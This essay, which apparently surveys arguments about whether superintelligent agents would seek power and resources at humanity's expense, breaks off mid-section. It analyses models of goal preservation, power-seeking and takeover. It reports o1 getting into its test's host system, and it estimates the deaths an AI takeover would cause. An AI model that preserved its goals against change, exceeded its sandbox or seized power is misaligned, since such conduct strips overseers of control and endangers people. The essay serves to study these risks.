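People sometimes reply to Gallow that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence so little that it would have little reason to hold back. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the agent's desires. An agent that likes calculating the digits of pi might hate to stop to collect resources. This is a good point, but some costs don't depend on desires. If an agent has to use one unit of energy to collect ten, it gains nine units whatever it wants, and better technology could improve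 the ratio. We still wouldn't know whether the agent minded collecting the energy.

### Drawing desires at random

To work out how much we can predict when an agent's goals are unknown, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that she has desires and that we know nothing about them. He represents her desires with a number for every "world", meaning every complete way things might turn out, including what she does. The better a world satisfies her, the higher its number.

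Her desires count as random if they meet three conditions. We expect the same number, on average, for every world. The number for a given world is as likely to exceed that average by some amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the numbers for others. Sia then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by how probable each world would be if she did it:

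*EU*(act) = *P*(world 1) · *D*(world 1) + *P*(world 2) · *D*(world 2) + …

Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because any set of desires can be reflected around the average, so that she dislikes whatever she liked before by the same amount. The reflected desires are just as likely as the originals, and if she prefers the first act with the original desires, she prefers the second with the reflected ones.

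When there are three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three such biases. One is that Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single known world, while each of two others might lead to any of four equally likely worlds. If the utilities of all the worlds follow the same bell curve, Sia has about a 40 per cent chance of choosing the predictable act and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. Averaging over four worlds makes an act's expected utility less extreme, so the predictable act is more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst.

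She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, but could first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. She might then reach any of three worlds: she keeps her desires and chooses *a*, keeps them and chooses *b*, or changes them and chooses *a*. She keeps her desires in two of these worlds, so if the values she assigns to all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

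Finally, Sia favours choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's games, she sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits nine times out of ten.

Acquiring resources is not on this list, and Gallow sees no general reason to add it. New technology can make the future harder to predict, so the bias against chance might count against acquiring it. The bias towards more choices could favour gathering resources in a particular decision, but he warns against treating the two as the same. Sia is drawn to choices that might lead to further choices, even if they might also lead to none. In his example of Russian roulette, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Only one plan takes the safe option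 at once, while many begin by pulling the trigger, so other things being equal she is more likely to play. Removing humans might also leave her with fewer decisions to make, since agents tend to force decisions on one another.

A bias is only a departure from equal odds, so an outcome it favors can still be unlikely. If you ask Gallow to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

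None of this is very reassuring, because Gallow also proves that a random Sia with *n* options chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If her options were to help some humans, ignore them or take their power station, the chance that she would take it would be at least one in four, which most people would consider a good reason to keep her away from it.

### Plans and first moves

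When Gallow posted a draft of the paper online, a reader objected that none of his models contained an action like acquiring resources or improving technology. The equal-odds result compares complete plans, but instrumental convergence is about how plans begin.

Agents with reflected desires can still begin in the same way. Suppose one agent loves paperclips, and its mirror image hates them equally. They rank finished plans in opposite orders, as Gallow's proof requires. But the first agent could use extra energy to make paperclips, and the second could use it to melt them down, so both may begin by getting the energy. The reader's example was a world described by a thousand numbers. An agent could change these directly by small amounts, or by larger amounts if it first improved its technology. Nearly all the best plans might begin with improving the technology, even though, for any two particular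 plans, an agent was equally likely to prefer either one.

Suppose an agent can either start work at once and bring about any one of three worlds, or gather fuel first and bring about any one of twelve others. If its desires are random in Gallow's sense and the value it assigns to each world comes from the same distribution, its favourite world has a 12 in 15 chance of being among the twelve. It therefore gathers fuel 80 per cent of the time, even though any given plan that uses the fuel has only an even chance of beating any given plan that doesn't.

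Gallow replied that he wanted to prove results about all decisions, not about one model, and that two of the biases he describes have opposite effects here. More plans begin by gathering fuel, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger in the reader's example. In the smaller case, the second effect can cancel the first. If the numbers follow a bell curve and each of the twelve plans might lead to any of four equally likely worlds of its own, the chance that the agent gathers fuel falls from 80 per cent to about 50 per cent.

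The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the equal-odds result to show that random agents have no tendency to acquire resources. Gallow's third bias seems to be a general version of the tendency the reader described. Getting a resource often lets the agent reach outcomes it otherwise couldn't. It may also make outcomes more certain, since spare fuel allows a second attempt if the first fails, and then both biases favour getting it. But Gallow is right that the answer depends on the decision, because gathering the fuel might take so long that the agent loses other options. Nobody else in the reader's example wants the fuel, so the example supports a tendency to gather resources but provides no evidence about competition.

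### Power that nobody can rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help us predict very much.

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow gives the outcomes a set of probabilities, which he calls a lottery. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. This definition doesn't mention the agent's goals, so it can apply to an agent whose goals are unknown.

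Tarsney assumes less than Gallow does about an agent's unknown goals. He assumes that swapping the values a utility function assigns to any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. He also assumes that no range of utility functions has zero probability, except that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He allows that the value of one outcome may be evidence about the value of another.

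Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with the larger range. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because it can then improve on the best lottery in the smaller range by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's options in this way if they helped with any end at all, though he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

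Gallow had dismissed results of this kind as uninteresting, because being able to have something can't make an agent worse off if getting it requires no sacrifice. In that sense, birthday candles are as convergent as power. Tarsney replies that his result also covers some cases where gaining power does require a sacrifice. An agent that strictly prefers the stronger position will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. How small depends on the agent's goals, so the result does little to predict what the agent would risk for a given amount of energy.

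Tarsney thinks a bigger difficulty is that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. He extends the comparison to positions that offer different outcomes by asking whether one position's range of lotteries would contain the other's if we relabelled the outcomes. Under a suitably strict version of this test, a random agent is still more likely to choose the more powerful position. But he proves that, under his assumptions about goals, no method that ranks every pair of positions can guarantee this.

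His proof compares two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. The first lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please gets one point from any of three outcomes and nothing from the fourth. An agent that is hard to please gets a point from only one outcome.

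| Agent | Expected points if it can rule out one outcome | Expected points if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants to rule out the one thing it dislikes, and the second wants to favour the one thing it likes. Tarsney's assumptions don't settle which kind of agent is more common, so we can't predict which position an unknown agent would take. The same problem could arise with resources. A thick wall might suit an agent with only a few disasters to avoid, while a rocket might be better for one that wanted to reach a single distant place.

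Tarsney's conclusions are stronger for agents with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility could be in no better position, whatever its goal. Absolute power is probably impossible, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks it would tempt most such agents unless they already had very good prospects without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power is dangerous, he thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence.

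This makes Tarsney's argument more worrying for humans who face one vastly superior agent than for several superintelligences that face one another. But even absolute power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so meek that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but leaves it to others to work out exactly when.

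### Red things and cubes

A universe of red cubes could satisfy both someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube. Katja Grace gives this example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), and adds that the two are probably at odds if both projects might fail for lack of energy. The smith and the gardener might similarly be at odds once the smith needs water for quenching.

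Grace thinks that an interest in controlling everything depends on being an agent that always does whatever maximises some utility function. Such an agent has a reason to take any opportunity to gain more leverage over the outcome. But a system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She calls these systems pseudo-agents, and argues that every physical agent is one, because perfect maximisation requires intractable calculations.

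Grace describes a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A slightly more capable system might also open and close the windows. Near the far end is a system that upgrades your house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees. She expects people to want systems well short of that, because they want a warm room but don't want the mining empire. For example, a system could make strategic plans for a company as a good manager would, without looking for strange new technologies that would increase profits.

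Maximisers may also have little use for the rest of the universe if they care mainly about the near future. Someone who most wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. Omohundro's robot has a reason to rob banks only if it cares about games it will play after the robbery. Grace notes that easily satisfied goals are another exception.

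Her argument is stronger against the claim that agents would compete for everything than against the claim that they would compete at all. Trees don't maximise a utility function in her sense, but they compete for light, and a tall tree can kill a shorter one by shading it. But if agents don't maximise one, there is much less reason to expect them to keep wanting more until they ran short of something, however much there was.

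### How common are the dangerous goals?

These authors disagree partly because they make different assumptions about which goals an unknown agent might have.

| | What they assume about the goals | What they conclude about resources |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Bostrom | A very wide range is possible, with no stated probabilities | Most agents would try to get more |
| Gallow | Each world's value is random and independent of the others | There is no general bias towards acquiring them |
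| Tarsney | Swapping outcomes makes no difference to how likely a goal is | Agents favour them when they clearly widen the options |
| Thorstad | Goals depend on how an agent learns and what it learns from | Little follows without evidence about the learning |
| Grace | Many systems may not be maximisers, or may have short-term goals | Wanting everything is a feature of some agents only |

Gallow's independence assumption is harder to accept than it looks. If an agent values a world with a million paperclips, we would normally expect it to value a similar world with a million and one. Under his assumption, the first preference is no evidence of the second. Tarsney doesn't assume independence, but treating all swaps as equally likely causes a similar problem. Ten outcomes that contain from one to ten paperclips can be ranked from best to worst in 3,628,800 ways. Only two of these rankings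 consistently follow the number of paperclips, one preferring more and the other fewer. Almost all the others have no obvious pattern, so most of the agents in these models have goals quite unlike the ones people usually worry about.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, who count the ways of reassigning an agent's values among the possible states. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to reassign the four values, and in 18 of them the best option is a crime. It doesn't follow that Thorstad was likely to become a criminal, or that he would have been more likely to become one if there had been more crimes to choose from.

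Counting also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In Turner's model, being shut down is a single state that an agent can never leave, and most ways of reassigning the values favour keeping other options open. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states, called Dreamland, in which the agent can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, most reassignments no longer favour staying out. This implies either that we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland or that the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second conclusion. The fuel example has the same weakness. Its 80 per cent came from counting twelve worlds on one side and three on the other, and a finer description could have split the three into thirty.

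He prefers to look at how an agent comes to have its goals. He thinks a system that learns about morality imperfectly, from imperfect but reasonable material, is much less likely to end up with terrible values than the counting suggests. As evidence, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do. His method also depends on knowing how an agent learned its goals, in which case they are not entirely unknown. It cannot be used on a superintelligence whose origins we know nothing about.

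Uncertainty also matters more for some uses of a prediction than for others. Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, but useless for predicting what the agent would do.

At least one of his results doesn't depend on how common different goals are. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers a position that widens its options in every direction, whatever it wants, unless it is indifferent to everything. So if more energy widened its options like this, and it could have more without giving up anything it cared about, we could predict that it would take the energy. Its choice would be much harder to predict if getting the energy meant destroying something, such as a forest, because some agents might not care about the forest and others might want nothing else.

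## The case that superintelligences would leave alone what humans need

An agent could want a lot of energy and still leave a forest standing if it could get the energy more easily elsewhere. Some people expect superintelligences to treat the whole Earth this way. They accept that such agents would need resources, but expect them to look in space or to want things that humans have no use for. Humans would then keep their air, water and sunlight because the superintelligences would have no interest in taking them.

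### Somewhere better to live

The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argues that humans and AIs have no reason to fight because they suit different places. Humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet. Machines could live almost anywhere, so they would have the entire universe to expand into, and Tipler expects them to leave the Earth for good. He compares the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated. Almost all of us left, and he doubts that anyone wants to return.

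But millions of people live in the Rift Valley today. Humans spread across the world without giving up the place they started from, and machines could do the same. Tipler also says that AIs will colonise the Moon and Mars or "perhaps, take the planets apart". An agent willing to take Mars apart would need a reason to spare the Earth. Tipler's reason is that AIs will be peaceful, because science depends on the free exchange of ideas and violence has declined as science has advanced. Even if he is right about scientists, they have to get on with other people because they need their ideas, and a superintelligence might not need ours.

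Machines also have a physical reason to leave Earth. The energy a computer uses becomes heat, which a planet can get rid of only by radiating it into space. If machines on Earth gave off as much heat as one per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, the average temperature would rise by roughly 0.7°C. Very large computers would therefore work better elsewhere. But the heat would probably become unbearable for humans long before it became a problem for the machines, so they might leave too late to spare us.

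### Wanting other things

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, predicts that the economies of humans and superintelligences would separate until they hardly interacted. It might seem to later generations of humans that superintelligence had never happened. The main reason given is that more intelligent beings value different kinds of resources. Bacteria "value" carbon, for example, while humans value money, love and internet memes. A superintelligence might want things we couldn't understand, for which the post uses the made-up word "hyperwaffles".

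Zimmermann's account of resources supports part of this case. If an agent's abilities help determine what it can use, a far more capable agent would surely have uses for things that are worthless to us. But to avoid competing with us, it would also have to stop needing the things we use.

A commenter replied that satisfying higher values has so far required "vast amounts of farming and strip-mining". People in love still have to eat, and memes travel through data centres that run on electricity. Our new wants added to our old needs and often increased them. Similarly, a superintelligence might need a great deal of ordinary energy to make hyperwaffles. We can't rule this out, because we don't know what hyperwaffles are. Predicting that a superintelligence would leave alone what humans need assumes something about its unknown needs, just as predicting competition does.

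The author also argues that resources are abundant beyond the Earth, which has only about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass. Humans would therefore need to be only slightly harder to take apart than everything else to gain some time. They could also give up materials that both sides wanted, for instance by making aircraft from wood composites instead of aluminium. The commenter objected that an agent starting on Earth would find the Earth's resources easier to reach. This seems right for the early stages, even though there are far more resources elsewhere.

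The author accepts that separation could fail if a superintelligence ran short of something before it had developed alternatives, or if its goals required things that humans value. When another reader asked why humans would survive while a superintelligence was still working out what it needed, the author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous. The post therefore describes a possible outcome after the transition, but gives little assurance that humanity would survive to reach it.

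### Taking both

Nate Soares, who proved the theorems about regions with Benson-Tilsen, responds to this hope in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that people who expect an AI to mine asteroids instead of the Earth wrongly assume it has to choose. An AI that was completely indifferent to humans could take the asteroids, the Sun and the biosphere, meaning all the living matter on Earth. Even though the Sun holds far more energy, the biosphere would still be worth taking if it held more energy than the AI would use to collect it.

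Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures suggest that it might, since burning everything alive on an average square metre of land would yield about 10⁸ joules, as much as ten days of sunlight. That could be useful to an agent that had only the Earth to draw on, but it would add very little for one that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, so burning all the living matter on it would yield about 1.5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in 40 millionths of a second.

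Soares thinks even a small boost could be worth having early on, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. An agent that launched its spacecraft a little sooner would catch a few more of them. But an agent that could cover the land with solar panels would collect the same energy ten days later, so burning the biosphere would not save it much time. (The panels would kill most of what lived under them anyway.)

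The Dyson sphere is a more serious threat than the fire. If it blocked the Earth's sunlight, the planet would freeze, even if the agent wanted nothing on it. Humans and the agent would be competing for sunlight even though the agent lived in space. Moving elsewhere, as Tipler imagines, would not prevent this.

Soares gives another reason a superintelligence might kill humans, unrelated to resources. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could endanger the first. He thinks killing humans would be easier than defending against whatever they built next. A commenter suggested that an AI would only need to destroy human technology, since eight billion people without it wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. But most people depend on supply chains for food, so many would die anyway.

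Soares argues that humans have spared cows partly because we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful to us. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and the rest are kept because some people like them. On this view, humans would be safe with an AI that liked having them around, but they couldn't count on being useful to it.

*Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future superintelligence, offers a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on affection. An agent that expects to learn much more should hesitate to destroy something it may later want, and bringing the biosphere back might take more resources than preserving it. This is a sensible reason to keep some record of life on Earth, but less clearly a reason to leave eight billion people where they are, because an agent might be satisfied with samples and a good archive.

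### Seventy-seven dollars

The Earth blocks very little of the Sun's light. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the Earth presents a disc of area π*R*² to light that is spreading over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Its share of the light is therefore:

*R*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An agent that collected all the sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares this to asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but won't give you.

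Yudkowsky is replying to people who think the size of the solar system would keep humans safe. He says that Arnault would happily spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted it, but that whether he spends the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Our survival would likewise depend almost entirely on whether a superintelligence wanted to keep us alive. If it did, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

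The comparison assumes that the agent wants all the sunlight. Superintelligences might instead take a few gigawatts each and stop. Yudkowsky answers that it takes only one that doesn't stop. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI to solve harder problems tends to make it more persistent. In a 2024 security test, for example, OpenAI's model o1 found that the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start, so it got into the system running the test and started a new copy. This is evidence of persistence in pursuing a set task, which is very different from wanting all the sunlight. But his point about numbers is a good one, because even if nearly all superintelligences were easily satisfied, a single exception could take the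 light unless the others stopped it.

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that humans could trade for their sunlight, since a far more capable agent could probably gain more from using the light than from anything we offered. The remaining possibility is that it would want to spare us for some other reason.

### At that price, who wouldn't?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the small numbers. He guesses that an AI would increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion by killing humans. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, because keeping the Earth habitable might slow an AI's expansion by about a month. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible even compared with the effect of that delay.

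Christiano thinks that if sparing humans takes so small a share of an AI's resources, it hardly matters what a perfectly indifferent AI would do, because an AI with even a slight preference about humans, for or against, would act on it. He reckons that one trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, to avoid killing people they don't much care about or even to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doubts that anyone can be confident an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine putting the chance of slight concern as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

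Christiano nevertheless thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He considers three other causes more likely than indifference. AIs that were still fairly weak might kill people, or threaten to, because they had no safer way to win. An AI might have a particular preference that was bad for us, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre or being too impatient to wait a month. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between powerful AIs.

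Suppose sparing the Earth would delay an agent by a week. A lone agent would lose almost nothing, because nearly all the galaxies would still be there. But an equal rival might use the week to claim half the galaxies the agent had hoped for. Both might therefore strip the Earth to avoid falling behind, although neither would have lost its share if both had waited. The humans would die because the agents were competing, even if there were far more than enough resources elsewhere. Arguments that consider one agent at a time, as Tipler's and Yudkowsky's mostly do, don't account for this danger.

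Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. He agreed that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But he expected it to act on this by building an improved imitation of us, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might remove the suffering from it, and he counts that as the AI killing us. He stressed that his post was only about utterly indifferent AIs, and that he had other reasons for expecting AIs not to care about us in a way that would help.

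He and Yudkowsky give some of those reasons in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could care slightly about people in many ways, very few of which would turn out well. An AI that wanted "free people" to get what they want might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might grant any wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and don't expect an AI to pick up such a preference at all.

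This is a fair warning against assuming that any amount of kindness, however small, would be enough. But the illustrations show only how slight concern could go wrong, not how often it would. An AI with a muddled wish to respect people might still leave their sunlight alone, especially if it was unsure what they wanted. Some of the outcomes Yudkowsky and Soares describe, such as life on a small world that an AI looks after badly, would be dreadful but would not be extinction.

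### Peaches and apples

A superintelligence might want to keep existing humans alive on Earth and still not do it. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader pointed out that caring slightly about something doesn't imply spending a small share of your money on it. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and they cost the same, you buy only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of your fruit budget on apples.

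Suppose an AI could claim four billion galaxies, and sparing the Earth would cost it one of them. Let *G* be the number of galaxies it ends up with and *w* the value it places on the Earth's survival. If it has a linear goal, meaning that each further galaxy is worth as much as the last, its utility might be:

*U* = *G* + *w* if it spares the Earth, and *U* = *G* if it does not

It spares the Earth only if *w* is greater than 1, so it must care more about the Earth than about a whole galaxy. The other 3,999,999,999 galaxies make no difference. But suppose each further galaxy is worth less than the last, in such a way that doubling its holdings always adds the same amount:

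*U* = ln *G* + *w* if it spares the Earth, and *U* = ln *G* if it does not

Giving up one galaxy out of four billion lowers this AI's utility by only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ units, so even a very slight concern for the Earth would outweigh the loss. The AI is generous because it has so many galaxies, whereas an AI with linear utility would be no more generous with four billion galaxies than with forty.

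Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the original post, replied that he meant something stronger than a faint liking for apples. He meant that the AI would be willing to use between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources to help us, however much that achieved. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, because most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, even if they thought the galaxy could hold more happiness. They don't judge an action only by the final arrangement of matter. The reader thought this made sense for humans but was a bad fit for AIs trained by trial and error to maximise a reward.

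The fact that an AI would give up little by sparing humans is weaker evidence that it would spare them than it seems. An observer could estimate how much the AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight without knowing anything about the AI's goals. Whether the AI would consider that a small sacrifice depends on how much the extra resources would advance its goals, and on whether it objects to taking things from those who already have them.

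### How many people would die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. He tries to estimate how many of the people alive at the time would die as a result, and calls the work low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

He thinks everybody would die if nothing gave the AIs a reason to keep them alive, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart. But he puts the chance of at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. The AIs might care a little themselves, or expect others, such as aliens who value human survival, to reward them for it. He puts the chance that a small motivation would fail to save people at about 20 per cent. The AIs might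 be impatient or locked in an industrial race. They might also simply never get round to it, as a company might never get round to something that would cost it a dollar and that nobody there was responsible for. The chance that a small motivation both exists and is enough is therefore:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

This is about 70 per cent. Greenblatt then adjusts for the chance that the AIs care a lot or don't want to expand quickly, and arrives at a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion would cause human extinction. He adds 4 per cent for AIs that actively want people dead or altered beyond recognition, and 5 per cent for deaths in the takeover itself if expansion hasn't already killed everyone. Overall he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die on average.

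One reader of Greenblatt's post accepted the structure of the argument but couldn't put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about humans above 10 to 15 per cent. The reader's main reason was that AIs would care about humans in the right way only if their training had gone very well, in which case they probably wouldn't have taken over. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with this estimate lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent, even with the same assumptions about how much AIs would give up by sparing the Earth.

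| | Cost of sparing humans, as a share of the AI's resources | Chance that the AI would care at least slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 4.5 parts in 10 billion, for the Earth's sunlight | Very low for concern that would actually help us |
| Christiano | One part in a billion to one in a trillion | At least 50 per cent |
| Greenblatt | Less than one part in a billion to preserve the Earth | About 85 per cent |
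| Greenblatt's reader | Not disputed | 10 to 15 per cent at most |

In reply to a similar objection, Greenblatt argued that humans give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent beings, although nobody designed them to. AIs trained on human writing might do the same. His critics answered that humans are only one example, and that minds formed in other ways could easily lack this trait. Neither side can settle this for agents that don't exist yet.

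Levin, writing in 2026, thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which about half of humanity dies. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they collapse, and then deaths can soar. He notes that most airliner accidents kill nobody, and that about half of those with any deaths kill everybody on board. If an AI took over, he would expect about 89 per cent of people to die on average.

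The human resistance he describes would mean that an AI has to give up more to spare people. Christiano's estimate is for an AI so powerful that this resistance would barely be noticeable. By leaving people alive, a weaker AI might risk everything it had gained, but its weakness might also give it reason to avoid provoking them.

All these estimates are guesses, and some have changed a lot without much new evidence. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then lowered it to about a third in one comment and 20 per cent in another. The estimates are most useful for showing which assumptions affect them.

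### Surviving on a small share

An AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to us might not leave the Earth as it is. Greenblatt notes that boiling the oceans and keeping people alive in a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and that scanning their brains and running them as computer programs would take fewer still. "Leaving humans alone" could therefore describe very different futures, and those that take the fewest resources involve a good deal of interference.

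*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, distinguishes humanity's survival from its keeping a large share of the universe. The author thinks AIs will probably take control of nearly everything and humanity will survive on what is left. Survival depends on the AIs caring at least slightly about human welfare. If they do, the author expects people to live very well, because a superintelligence could make extremely efficient use of whatever resources it gave them.

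A small share of the universe would still be enormous by our standards. About four billion galaxies are within reach, so one billionth of them would be four galaxies, with hundreds of billions of stars. Even a trillionth would include several hundred million stars. But some things humans might want would need a larger share. People who hoped to become as capable as the strongest AIs would not have enough matter for the computing, and after the stars had burned out, a smaller stock of energy would run out sooner. The author thinks humanity could have had far more by waiting, perhaps for a thousand years, until it knew how to build superintelligence safely.

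One commenter called this future a fragile equilibrium, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, while AIs that valued them slightly more would give them a real say. Another asked about a superintelligence in a hurry to convert the biosphere into computers. The author conceded that a sufficiently stingy one could kill everyone alive today and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

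Whether superintelligences would leave us what we need thus also depends on what we want. People who wanted only a warm planet and enough to eat might not compete at all with an AI that took everything else, but people who also wanted the other galaxies would compete with it even if it never touched the Earth.

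## The case that plenty turns competition into mutual gain

Two agents that each want as many galaxies as possible will compete however many there are. But they might see no point in fighting if each could gain an enormous amount by cooperating and rather little more by taking the other's share. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He grants that dividing a fixed stock of resources sets people against each other, and that scarcity has been a powerful cause of war. But he thinks advanced AI could enlarge the stock so much that how people divided it would matter far less. He calls the resulting futures "Paretotopian", meaning that almost everyone would be better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

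Drexler writes about people, companies and states. Whether his argument also covers superintelligences with unknown goals depends on how much they would value more resources once they had plenty.

### Ten doublings and one

Suppose two parties each hold half of everything, and they could multiply the total by 1,000 if they cooperated. Drexler measures value on a logarithmic scale, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If they share the growth equally, each ends up with 1,000 times what it had, which is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Taking the other party's half as well would double its holdings only once more, so on this scale the growth is worth about ten times as much as the theft.

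Drexler also considers a total that grows by only 50 per cent, and a greedy party that takes 90 per cent instead of everything. Counted in doublings from where they started, the parties do as follows:

| Growth of the total | Split | Greedy party | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 90 and 10 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
| 50 per cent | 50 and 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50 per cent | 90 and 10 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
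| 1,000-fold | 50 and 50 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 90 and 10 | 10.8 | 7.6 |

Greed more than doubles the greedy party's gain when growth is 50 per cent, but adds less than a tenth to it when growth is 1,000-fold. The other party ends up poorer than it began in the first case, but does very well in the second, even with its small share. Drexler gives 3.5 per cent a year as typical growth for the world economy. At that rate, 1,000-fold growth would take about 200 years, so nobody has yet had to make a decision while expecting so much growth.

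However, greed adds the same 0.8 of a doubling whether or not the total grows. For an agent with logarithmic utility, plenty doesn't make the other party's share any less tempting, but it does give the agent more to lose. If a failed grab would wreck the cooperation and leave the agent where it started, it would be risking ten doublings to gain one, and would need a better than 91 per cent chance of success to make that worthwhile. But if it could lose at most half its holdings, it would be risking one doubling to gain one, and anything better than an even chance would be enough, both before and after the growth. The argument therefore holds only if fighting is very destructive or cooperation is very fragile. Drexler does include the costs of conflict in his case, and mentions global destruction as one of them.

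He also notes that a logarithmic scale misdescribes what people want. It counts every doubling as equal, but most of us would be far keener to double our present income than to double a windfall that had already changed our lives. He concludes that people judge outcomes from their present position, so it matters that they face one big decision in advance rather than a long series of small ones. This helps his argument if the parties settle the division beforehand and can't reopen it. If they can, someone who has become used to being a thousand times richer may start to want twice as much.

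The calculation changes if value rises in proportion to resources. If the original total is 1, each party begins with 0.5 and would have 500 after sharing the growth, a gain of 499.5. Taking the other half would add another 500, about as much as the party gains from growth. Trying to take it would therefore be roughly a fair bet at even odds, even if failure meant losing the growth.

### A certain half or a chance of everything

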